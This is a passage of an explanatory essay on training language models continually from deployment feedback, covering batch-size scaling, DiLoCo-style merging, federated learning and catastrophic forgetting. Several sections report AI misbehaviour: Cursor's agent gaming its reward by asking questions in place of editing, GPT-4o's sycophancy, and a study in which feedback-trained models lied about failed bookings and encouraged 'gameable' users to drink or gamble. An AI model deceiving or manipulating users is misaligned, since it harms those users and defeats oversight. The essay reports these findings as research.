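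In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits that the agent made, and there was no penalty for code that it didn't write. The agent could therefore avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a clarifying question. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the agent no reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

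Jackson and colleagues argue that live training offers some protection against reward hacking. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will notice when they don't get it, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is true if the reward captures what users want. But Cursor wrote the reward rules for interpreting what users did, and in both cases the rules had a loophole. Someone had to be watching the right graph to notice that the agent had almost stopped editing.

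Feedback will also become scarcer as agents take on longer jobs. Cursor expects users to check in only every few hours and to judge finished work instead of single edits. Those judgments should be clearer, but there will be fewer per million tokens, which is the same problem Ord describes.

### Recommender systems

Companies that rank videos and advertisements were training on live user behaviour well before Cursor. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Recommendation models of this type store a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item, alongside a neural network shared by all users. Monolith matches each recommendation with what the user then did, trains on the result, and sends the changed embeddings to the live service about once a minute.

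Sending only the changes makes this practical. The full models are several terabytes, but if 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes. The shared network changes more slowly, and ByteDance copies it to the live service only once a day, when traffic is low.

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit on a public set of advertising data covering seven days. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two into pieces and tested the model on each piece before training on it. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% without further training, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates, and 79.80% with half-hourly updates. A week-long live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models showed a much larger improvement, between 14% and 18%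 on each day. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the improvement was larger in the live test.

ByteDance had to train Monolith on delayed and unbalanced feedback. A person may buy something days after seeing it, so the system has to store the data it had at the time until the purchase is recorded. Ignored recommendations can also outnumber the ones people act on by orders of magnitude, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored ones and then corrects its predictions for the imbalance. Monolith still learned despite both problems, which suggests that delayed and sparse feedback alone wouldn't prevent a chatbot from learning.

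However, a recommender has three advantages over a chatbot. First, it is built to predict clicks, which it can record exactly, whatever one thinks of the video. Second, what it learns goes out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues remark that a user's interests can change within a minute while language barely changes over centuries, so a video service gains far more from learning immediately than a chatbot would from most of its conversations. Third, much of what the system learns about one person goes into that person's embedding, where it does little harm to other users. In a language model without separate weights for each user, every lesson changes the weights that serve everyone.

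### When users reward the wrong thing

A chatbot's developer wants good answers, and users' approval is only a stand-in for them. The Meta team trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive one got 28% more. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the aggressive version lost more helpfulness than the moderate one. Giving hearts too much weight also led to repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals as well, since few users send a heart after a refusal.

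OpenAI released a more serious version of this fault on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

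The update had introduced a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode can't show how much of the damage came from the ratings alone.

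User feedback misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update, because users' approval is a poor test of whether a model has learned to please them. The small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

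This was a periodic release, so it was slower than the parallel learning Steinhardt had in mind. But OpenAI had pooled feedback from many conversations into one set of weights, and the result reached ChatGPT's users within two days. An online system that updated every few hours could spread a similar fault faster, although each update would be smaller and might be easier to undo.

### Practice at manipulation

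Steinhardt worried that a model might use its 114 years of experience an hour to learn manipulation, which he treated as a kind of misuse. He pointed out that con artists get good at tricking people by practising on hundreds of victims, and that a model could practise on several orders of magnitude more.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had trained to be safe, and trained it in repeated rounds on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model answered prompts, and a second language model, playing the user, rated the answers from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers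 updated the weights on these examples and used the new version in the next round. They prepared 128,000 opening prompts for 28 situations of four kinds: therapy-style conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged people who wanted to drink, gamble or steal. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

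At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers made most of them sensible and only a few "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their bad habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. It could also learn from an arbitrary clue. In a version with equal numbers of both groups, the background information differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red as gameable. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to tell the groups apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

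The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, although it made the model score better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were gameable, those tests showed no change from the original model. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from lying about completed bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

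These experiments show that ordinary training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real people. The users were language models, and the researchers chose situations where honest answers would get less approval. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. In longer ones, of up to ten, the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. Nothing in the paper suggests that the model became more persuasive than a skilled human, which is what Steinhardt feared. The GPT-4o episode makes it more believable that the basic mechanism works outside the laboratory, since ratings from real users seem to have pushed the model towards telling people what they wanted to hear.

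Steinhardt therefore seems partly wrong to emphasize the amount of practice. The small Llama model learned to deceive after far less than 114 years of conversation, because the feedback rewarded deception directly. Deployment provides plenty of evidence about what pleases people but much less about whether an answer was true or helped them, so a model that learned from all its users could easily learn more about what they like than about how to solve their problems.

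Running many copies would matter most for learning about rare kinds of users. If 2% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in July 2025 were gameable, that would be 14 million people. A single copy talking to one person at a time would meet them too rarely to learn to treat them differently. A million copies would talk to about 20,000 of them at once, and if the developer merged what those copies learned, every copy would learn how to treat gameable users.

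## Merging the updates of many copies

The third premise requires that merging the copies' updates loses little of what they learned, whether about gameable users or software faults. Merging loses nothing as long as all copies have the same weights. The training loss on a batch is the average of the losses on its examples, so its gradient is the average of the examples' gradients. If a thousand copies each compute a gradient from one conversation and a server averages the gradients, the result is the gradient that one machine would have computed from all thousand conversations, apart from rounding errors.

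Ordinary large-scale training relies on this fact. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) call data-parallel training the default approach for large language models. In this approach, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and computes the gradient for its share of the batch. The groups average their gradients and all make the same update, so their weights are still identical when the next batch arrives.

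The average of a million gradients may be hardly better than the average of a thousand, depending on how much the gradients vary from example to example.

### How large a batch can usefully be

Steinhardt based his claim that merging wastes little on McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, who worked out when a larger batch stops helping. Let G be the true gradient, the one a developer would get by averaging over all the data, and |G|² the sum of the squares of its slopes. The gradient from a single example scatters around G. The covariance matrix Σ describes this scatter, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the slopes. Averaging over B independent examples divides the variance by B, so the noise in a batch, relative to the signal, is

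tr(Σ) / (B × |G|²) = B_noise / B, where B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Suppose a network has only two weights, with true slopes of 3 and 4, so |G|² is 25. If the slopes from single examples have variances of 1,000 and 1,500, tr(Σ) is 2,500 and the gradient noise scale, B_noise, is 2,500 / 25 = 100. In a batch of 100 examples, the noise is as large as the signal.

The next step is to find how much progress an update makes. Assume for simplicity that the loss curves equally in every direction, with curvature h. An update with learning rate ε changes the loss, on average, by

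−ε|G|² + ½ε²h(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, and noise increases it. With the best choice of ε, the gain is

gain per update = largest possible gain / (1 + B_noise/B)

where the largest possible gain, |G|²/2h, is what a noiseless gradient would achieve. A batch as large as the noise scale gets half of it, a batch a tenth as large gets 9%, and a batch ten times as large gets 91%.

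Now let S be the number of updates that a training run needs to reach some level of performance, and S_min the number it would need with noiseless gradients. If the noise scale stays constant during the run, S = S_min(1 + B_noise/B). The number of examples the run uses, E, is B × S, which works out as E_min(1 + B/B_noise). Here E_min is B_noise × S_min, the fewest examples that could be enough, and a run approaches it only by using very small batches. Moving the ones to the left and multiplying gives the trade-off:

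(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = (B_noise/B)(B/B_noise) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min, which in this simple model equals the noise scale. At that size both brackets equal 1, so the run needs twice the minimum number of updates (S = 2S_min) and twice the minimum number of examples (E = 2E_min). The table shows the trade-off for a critical batch size of 4 million tokens and an S_min of 10,000 updates.

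| Tokens per batch | Updates needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 110,000 | 44 billion |
| 4 million | 20,000 | 80 billion |
| 40 million | 11,000 | 440 billion |
| 4 billion | 10,010 | 40 trillion |

The last row uses 500 times as many tokens as the second but only halves the number of updates. More copies can bring the number of updates close to S_min but never below it.

Real networks don't meet these assumptions, but the curve still fits well. Across eight kinds of task, from recognizing digits to playing video games, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. The critical size ranged from 20 images for a small image network to more than 10 million observations for the five-a-side video game Dota 2. The critical batch size also tended to grow by a factor of ten or more during a training run, because |G| shrinks as the model improves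 while the noise stays about the same.

McCandlish and colleagues expected more noise in tasks where rewards are rare or long delayed. This supports Steinhardt's argument, because users' feedback is both rare and late. A single heart or rejected edit gives very little information about how to change billions of weights, so a developer would need to use a large batch of them for each update, as Cursor does.

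### Measurements on language models

The noise scale turned out to be a poor guide for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on two open models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took checkpoints from different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens, in separate runs with different batch sizes. The critical size was the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses with smaller batches. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower. A 2026 guide to training software, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, accordingly treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate.

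So Steinhardt's source was too pessimistic about language models, and his claim that batches in the millions waste little holds up. Merrill and colleagues also retrained the smaller model, increasing the batch size as the critical size grew. The retrained model reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates.

The amount of data matters more than the size of the network. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) finds that the critical size grows when a model trains on more tokens and hardly changes when the model gets larger. A later paper, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), gives the fitted formula, in which D is the number of training tokens:

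critical batch size in tokens ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

For Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 22 million, close to what Merrill and colleagues measured. However, 5.5 trillion is far more than the 152 billion tokens for which the later paper used the formula.

In recent experiments, reinforcement learning stopped benefiting from larger batches at a few thousand attempts per update. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent trained a 30-billion-weight model on mathematics problems until it scored about 77% on two competition exams. They varied the number of problems per update, with eight attempts at each, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

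| Attempts per update | Updates to target | Total attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Up to 8,192 attempts per batch, increasing the batch size proportionally reduced the number of updates the model needed. Beyond that size, the model needed 60% more attempts in total. These counts are approximate because the researchers tested the model only at intervals, but the change is clear.

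This benefit depends on changing the learning rate with the batch size. When the Tencent team doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 attempts but kept the learning rate the same, the model needed two thirds more attempts to reach the target.

Other recipes reach the limit sooner. Generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from each round of them. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, made eight updates per round with a small mathematics model. As they raised the learning rate tenfold, the critical number of attempts per round fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. They also removed a common safeguard that limits how far the model can move from the version that made the attempts. Without it, training collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 total attempts, whether each round held 512 attempts or 4,096, even though larger rounds made the gradients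 less noisy.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models to find posts that break a platform's rules. When 90% of its warnings were right, the model caught 18% of these posts with a training batch size of 128, 81% with 1,024 and 85% with 2,048. A batch size of 4,096 brought no further gain.

### A batch every half second

A million copies produce 720 billion tokens a day, or 8.3 million a second. At that rate, a batch of 4 million tokens would fill in about half a second, and a batch of 17 million, the critical size that Merrill and colleagues found, would fill in about two seconds.

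The developer couldn't make updates that fast with the equipment behind Olmo 3, whose main training run averaged about six seconds per update. That pace allows about 15,000 updates a day. With batches of 4 million tokens, those updates would use 60 billion tokens, or 8% of what the copies produced. Using everything would require batches of 48 million tokens. If the trade-off formula holds and the critical batch size is 17 million tokens, raising the batch size from 17 million to 48 million would cut the number of updates needed by about a third but nearly double the number of tokens needed. A faster cluster could fit more updates into the day, which would help more than collecting more text.

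On-policy training is much slower because, as with Cursor Tab, each round has to wait for feedback on the latest weights. The Tencent team's 15 large updates took over half an hour each. If an agent's typical task takes an hour, there can be at most 24 rounds a day, however many copies are working. A million copies that each finish one task an hour would supply a million attempts per round, about 120 times the largest batch Tencent could use without waste. Work from all of a developer's customers is more varied than competition mathematics, so its critical batch size is probably larger. In the Dota experiments, the five-a-side game had a much larger noise scale than the one-on-one version. But the critical size would have to be over a hundred times larger for a million copies to improve the model much more per round than a few thousand would.

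The number of rounds matters most when, as with calculus, each lesson depends on the one before. Suppose a task has three steps, the model gets each step right 1% of the time, and it can try a step only after getting the previous one right. If a million copies each try the task once, about 10,000 get past the first step, 100 get past the second, and one finishes. The developer then has plenty of evidence about the first step but almost none about the third. If the next update raises the success rate on the first step to 90%, about 9,000 copies get past the second step in the second round and 90 finish. If another update raises the success rate on the second step to 90% as well, about 8,100 finish in the third round.

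A million copies can learn each step in one round instead of many, but they still need a round for each step. A single learner could spend 2,500 years repeating such cycles of trying and improving, each time starting from what it had just learned.

Near-duplicate requests also make averaging less useful, because the formula for the noise in a batch assumes independent examples. If the noise in any two copies' gradients has a correlation ρ, and each gradient alone has a variance of σ², then the average over n copies has a variance of

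σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

A million copies cut the variance by a factor of a million if their errors are uncorrelated, but with a correlation of 0.01 they cut it only as much as 100 independent copies would, because adding copies can't remove an error they all share. A developer can reduce the shared error by mixing in data from other days or sampling fewer of the common requests, but then the model no longer learns equally from every copy.

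Rare lessons have the opposite problem, because averaging dilutes them. If ten copies out of a million encounter an unusual software fault, their gradients together get a hundred-thousandth of the weight in the day's average. Surprising results partly offset this, because they usually produce larger gradients than requests the model already handles well. A developer could also train on those ten examples repeatedly, if there were a way to identify them. Simply pooling all the updates would favour what many users have in common, even though the main advantage of a million copies over one is that they see rare events.

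### Copies that have drifted apart

So far, every copy has had the same weights when it computed its gradient. If the copies keep updating separately, their weights drift apart, and averaging is no longer exact. In the worst case, averaging two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is (w² − 1)². One copy settles at w = 1 and another at w = −1, both with a loss of zero. Their average is w = 0, where the loss is 1. Copies that start from the same trained model and don't move far from it usually stay in the same low-loss region, so averaging them often works, but with some drop in performance.

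A developer might accept this loss if it cannot collect customers' data in one place, or if the connections between its data centres are slow. It might also do so if it later wanted to share what the London firm's private weights had learned.

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that cannot leave its owner. A server sends the model to each participant, such as a phone or a hospital. Each participant updates the model several times on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes, giving more weight to participants with more data, and sends out the new model. If each participant takes only one plain gradient step and all batches are the same size, this is the same as data-parallel training. Taking more steps between averages reduces communication but lets the participants' models drift further apart.

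In recent tests, merging of this kind often works almost as well as training on all the data in one place. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) fine-tunes language models for medicine and finance and gets results close to those of centralized training, even when the participants have different kinds of data. In *Med-MMFL* (2026), a medical benchmark, the difference is usually below 1 to 1.5%, but on one set of chest X-rays the centrally trained model is nearly 7% more accurate.

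How much performance merging loses can also vary from model to model on the same data. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains three models that control robots, using eight participants who each have five tasks of their own. Compared with central training, one model loses nothing, another loses 5.75 percentage points, and the third loses 14.75. When the researchers move objects to new positions, the federated models do relatively better. Each participant's model can memorize where objects were in its own five tasks, and averaging keeps what the eight models share and cancels much of the rest. Here it cancels memorized positions that don't help once the objects move, but it could also cancel something useful that only one participant's model had learned.

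### DiLoCo and its successors

Google researchers adapted the federated approach to pretraining and called it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Each copy trains separately on its share of the data for a number of steps, often 30, and then sends the server the change in its weights. The server averages these changes and applies the average with some momentum, so the shared weights also keep moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. All copies then continue from the new shared weights. Synchronizing every 30 steps cuts communication by a factor of about 30. Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion weights with over 100 times less communication than usual.

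Drift raises the final loss less in larger models and more when there are more copies. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128 copies, and *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 96. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than with data-parallel training on the same amount of data. IsoLoCo is a version of DiLoCo that averages differently, and AdamW and SPlus are rules for turning a gradient into an update.

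| Experiment | Weights | Copies | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 35 million | 8 | 3.9% |
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 178 million | 128 | 16.5% |
| Horoi and colleagues, IsoLoCo | 178 million | 128 | 9.7% |
| Belilovsky and colleagues, AdamW | 512 million | 96 | 12% |
| Belilovsky and colleagues, SPlus | 512 million | 96 | 2.1% |

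A small percentage increase in the loss can mean a much worse model, because the loss is a logarithm. The 1.1% increase means that the model gives the right token about 2.5% less probability on average, and the 16.5% increase means about 38% less.

Drift is only one cause. When Belilovsky and colleagues had the copies average after every step, before they could drift, the loss with AdamW was still almost 10% higher with 64 copies. This happens because AdamW rescales each slope by its recent size before changing the weight. Suppose one copy finds a slope of +10 and another a slope of −1. Their average is +4.5, so the weight should go down. But if each copy first rescales its slope to a size of one, the two changes are equal and opposite, and the weight stays where it is. The server should therefore average the slopes first and then compute a single update. SPlus also rescales, but in a way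 that averages better.

Copies can train at different speeds and still share what they learn. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google DeepMind team let eight copies train at their own pace while a central program merged the updates that were ready, giving more weight to copies that had processed more text. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion parameters, matched those trained the ordinary way. The team also simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year. The cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% under data-parallel training. A developer could therefore learn from copies in many data centres without stopping whenever a copy failed.

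Updates that arrive too late can still do harm. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) delays the copies' updates in an experiment on a tiny model of 10 million weights. DiLoCo's usual merging rule raises the loss from 7.6 to 68, and to 143 with a longer delay. A rule that accounts for the delay keeps the loss below 8.

The method also works outside a single company. *Covenant-72B* describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers and paid participants could help train over ordinary internet connections, without needing anyone's permission.

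*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes a scheme that rewards participants according to the weight changes they send in. *Covenant-72B* (2026) finds the resulting model competitive with models of similar size trained on central clusters, such as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, although the models differ in their data and training methods.

### Merging finished specialists

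Model merging combines copies just once, after each has finished its own training. The usual method, called task arithmetic, starts from the weights the copies had in common and adds up the changes:

merged weight = original weight + λ × (change 1 + change 2 + …)

The developer chooses λ by testing. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, training on legal work raises it to 0.56, and training on code lowers it to 0.46. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 0.52, which is a smaller increase than legal training produced and the opposite of the change produced by training on code. Across billions of weights, many such conflicts cancel out or don't matter, but some make the merged model perform worse. As Horoi and colleagues explain, a merged model often does better across all the tasks than any one specialist, but worse than each specialist at its own task. The shortfall grows with the number of specialists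 and the length of their training.

They also point out that DiLoCo is model merging repeated many times, with short periods of training in between. So they tried five merging methods in place of DiLoCo's plain averaging, with eight copies and no momentum. The only one that helped much evens out the strength of the averaged change across its different directions, so that a few strong ones don't dominate. It lowered the loss from 2.990 to 2.929, compared with 2.881 for data-parallel training. IsoLoCo is this method with momentum added.

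A developer that can collect its customers' conversations doesn't have to merge copies whose weights have drifted apart. It can send the transcripts to one cluster, compute every gradient from the same weights, and average the gradients exactly. The DiLoCo experiments don't show whether a deployed model would keep its existing skills while learning from a day of customers' requests, because their copies trained from scratch on samples of the same mixture of text. Those requests are a much narrower mixture than the one the deployed model learned its skills from.

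## Why new training damages old skills, and methods that limit the damage

A day's requests leave out many of a model's skills, and an ordinary update does nothing to protect those skills because it only lowers the loss on the new examples. The fourth premise, that writing the merged updates into the weights spares the model's other skills, is therefore often false with plain fine-tuning. A developer needs a training method that protects them.

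### Forgetting with two weights

A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁ × (first input) + w₂ × (second input)

Suppose the network has weights (1, 1) and has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3, but it currently gives 1. Only w₁ affects this output, because the second input is zero, so the updates raise w₁ from 1 to 3 and leave w₂ unchanged. With weights (3, 1), the network gets the new example right, but the input (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

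The network could have learned both examples. The old one requires w₁ + w₂ = 2 and the new one requires w₁ = 3, so the weights (3, −1) satisfy both. Training on the two examples together finds these weights. Suppose the program alternates between the examples, correcting the network fully on one before switching to the other. After each correction on the new example, the network's answer to the old one is 4, then 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and it keeps approaching 2. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. It works here because only the old example produces a slope for w₂.

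The developer could also allow only changes to the weights that don't change the old answer. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount keeps their sum at 2, so the network can go straight from (1, 1) to (3, −1) without training on the old example again. But this requires knowing which changes are safe, which is easy with one old example and two weights but very hard with billions of weights and skills that nobody has listed.

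A cruder protection is to penalise every change to the weights. If the penalty for moving w₁ away from 1 counts as much as the error on the new example, training settles at w₁ = 2, and both answers are wrong by 1. A heavier penalty makes the old answer more accurate and the new one less accurate, and a lighter penalty does the reverse. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, reduces the trade-off by penalising changes more heavily in the weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. It wouldn't help here, because both weights matter equally to the old answer.

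Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, who work on reinforcement learning, claim that forgetting is curable. The two-weight network supports their claim, since its forgetting came from how the program updated it, not from a lack of capacity. *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, a 2019 paper by Javed and Martha White, adds some experimental support. They trained the early layers of a small network so that later updates would interfere with each other less, and it could then learn a long series of handwritten characters with much less forgetting. But a model that serves everyone also has to keep skills that nobody thought to test, which the experiment didn't require.

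Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of picture apart, and scored them only on the current task. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a far simpler linear network achieves. They preserved the ability to learn by continually resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to random values. A model updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer is, goes through about 1,750 rounds a year. Composer's rounds are all about coding, so they differ much less than Dohare's tasks, but a developer planning to update the same weights for years would have to watch for a decline in the model's ability to learn.

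### Reciting a fact and using it

Even if an update damages nothing, the model may not be able to use what it learned. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact to Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights in one of two ways. One repeated the fact in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge. They then tested the models on new questions. Some required only recalling the fact, but others required using it as a step in reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside.

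Models trained on the repeated statement often recited the fact without answering the question. Their scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer containing the fact than when they required the right conclusion. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. More repetition brought no consistent improvement, but training on 24 different ways of asking for the fact cut the gap to 5.4 points, even though none of them showed how to apply the fact.

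Training on a sentence makes each of its words more likely after the words that come before it. A question that depends on the sentence may start from different words, so the update may do little for the answer. If the sentence is in the context window, the network can use it directly to compute the answer. Reversals are a familiar example. A model fine-tuned on "The mayor of Ashby is Joan Pell" may be unable to name the town Joan Pell runs, although it answers readily when the sentence is in its context window.

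Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information in context and through fine-tuning. They found that in-context learning can generalize more flexibly, with exceptions that included some reversals fine-tuned models could handle when the fact belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. An earlier comparison by Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, was more favorable to fine-tuning. It pointed out that previous studies had compared models of different sizes. With the same models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights, and the same number of examples, the fine-tuned models generalized well to unfamiliar data. The two results are compatible because Mosbach's models were learning a task from a few examples, while Lampinen and Chaudhry's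 had to draw conclusions from facts.

Lampinen and Chaudhry's remedy is to have the model draw conclusions while the information is in its context, then add those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, went further and trained a model to write better study notes for itself. Their system, SEAL, shows the model a passage and has it write several implications. A copy of the model fine-tunes on these notes and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of notes that led to good answers.

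Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on one passage at a time, without notes, barely raised the share of questions it answered correctly, from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding notes the model wrote before any training in note-writing raised this to 39.7%, and notes from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of training in note-writing, the small model reached 47.0% with its own notes, or 43.8% when it learned 200 passages in one batch. This training takes a lot of compute because scoring each set of notes means fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on the same loop with the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model.

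In parallel learning, the server should therefore turn a user's correction into many varied examples before training, rather than train only on the user's original sentence. A model can write these examples.

### Twenty facts in a row

Learning one fact at a time is harder, because each update starts from weights that earlier lessons have already changed. O'Neill's team taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty facts in sequence, then asked it about the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples.

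How the researchers taught the later facts mattered much more than how they taught the earlier one. They taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and tried every combination of the two kinds of training:

| How the model learned the first fact | Correct answers about it after ten repeated-statement lessons | After ten varied lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

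Forgotten facts also partly remained in the model. In 54 cases where the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, the researchers measured the probability it assigned to a plain statement of that fact. Typically, 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained. So the later lessons had mostly damaged the model's ability to use the fact in an answer, which gives some support to the view that forgetting is curable.

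Still, 46% is a poor result after only twenty facts, and SEAL also forgets. When Zweiger's team updated its weights after each passage in a series, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, although the model didn't collapse. SEAL's training rewarded notes only for how much they helped the model learn the current passage, and didn't penalize forgetting earlier ones.

### Replay and low-rank adapters

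Replay is the most direct protection, and a model's developer can use it more easily than an outsider because the developer has the original training data. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) call replay effective but object that it scales badly, because the amount of data to replay grows as the model learns more. Modern models also go through several stages of training, so the replayed data have to preserve both knowledge from pretraining and instruction-following.

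At batches of 4 million tokens, the equipment behind Olmo 3 could train on about 60 billion tokens a day. If half of each batch is old text, only 30 billion of those tokens can be new experience. The added expense is significant, but it wouldn't stop a large company.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the change instead. It freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to some of the network's tables of numbers:

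new table = original table + B × A

For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns. The program then trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8% as many. The number 16 is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. A developer can keep the addition in a separate file and remove it later, which makes LoRA convenient for a single customer such as the London firm. This protects the shared model only as long as nobody merges the file into the shared weights.

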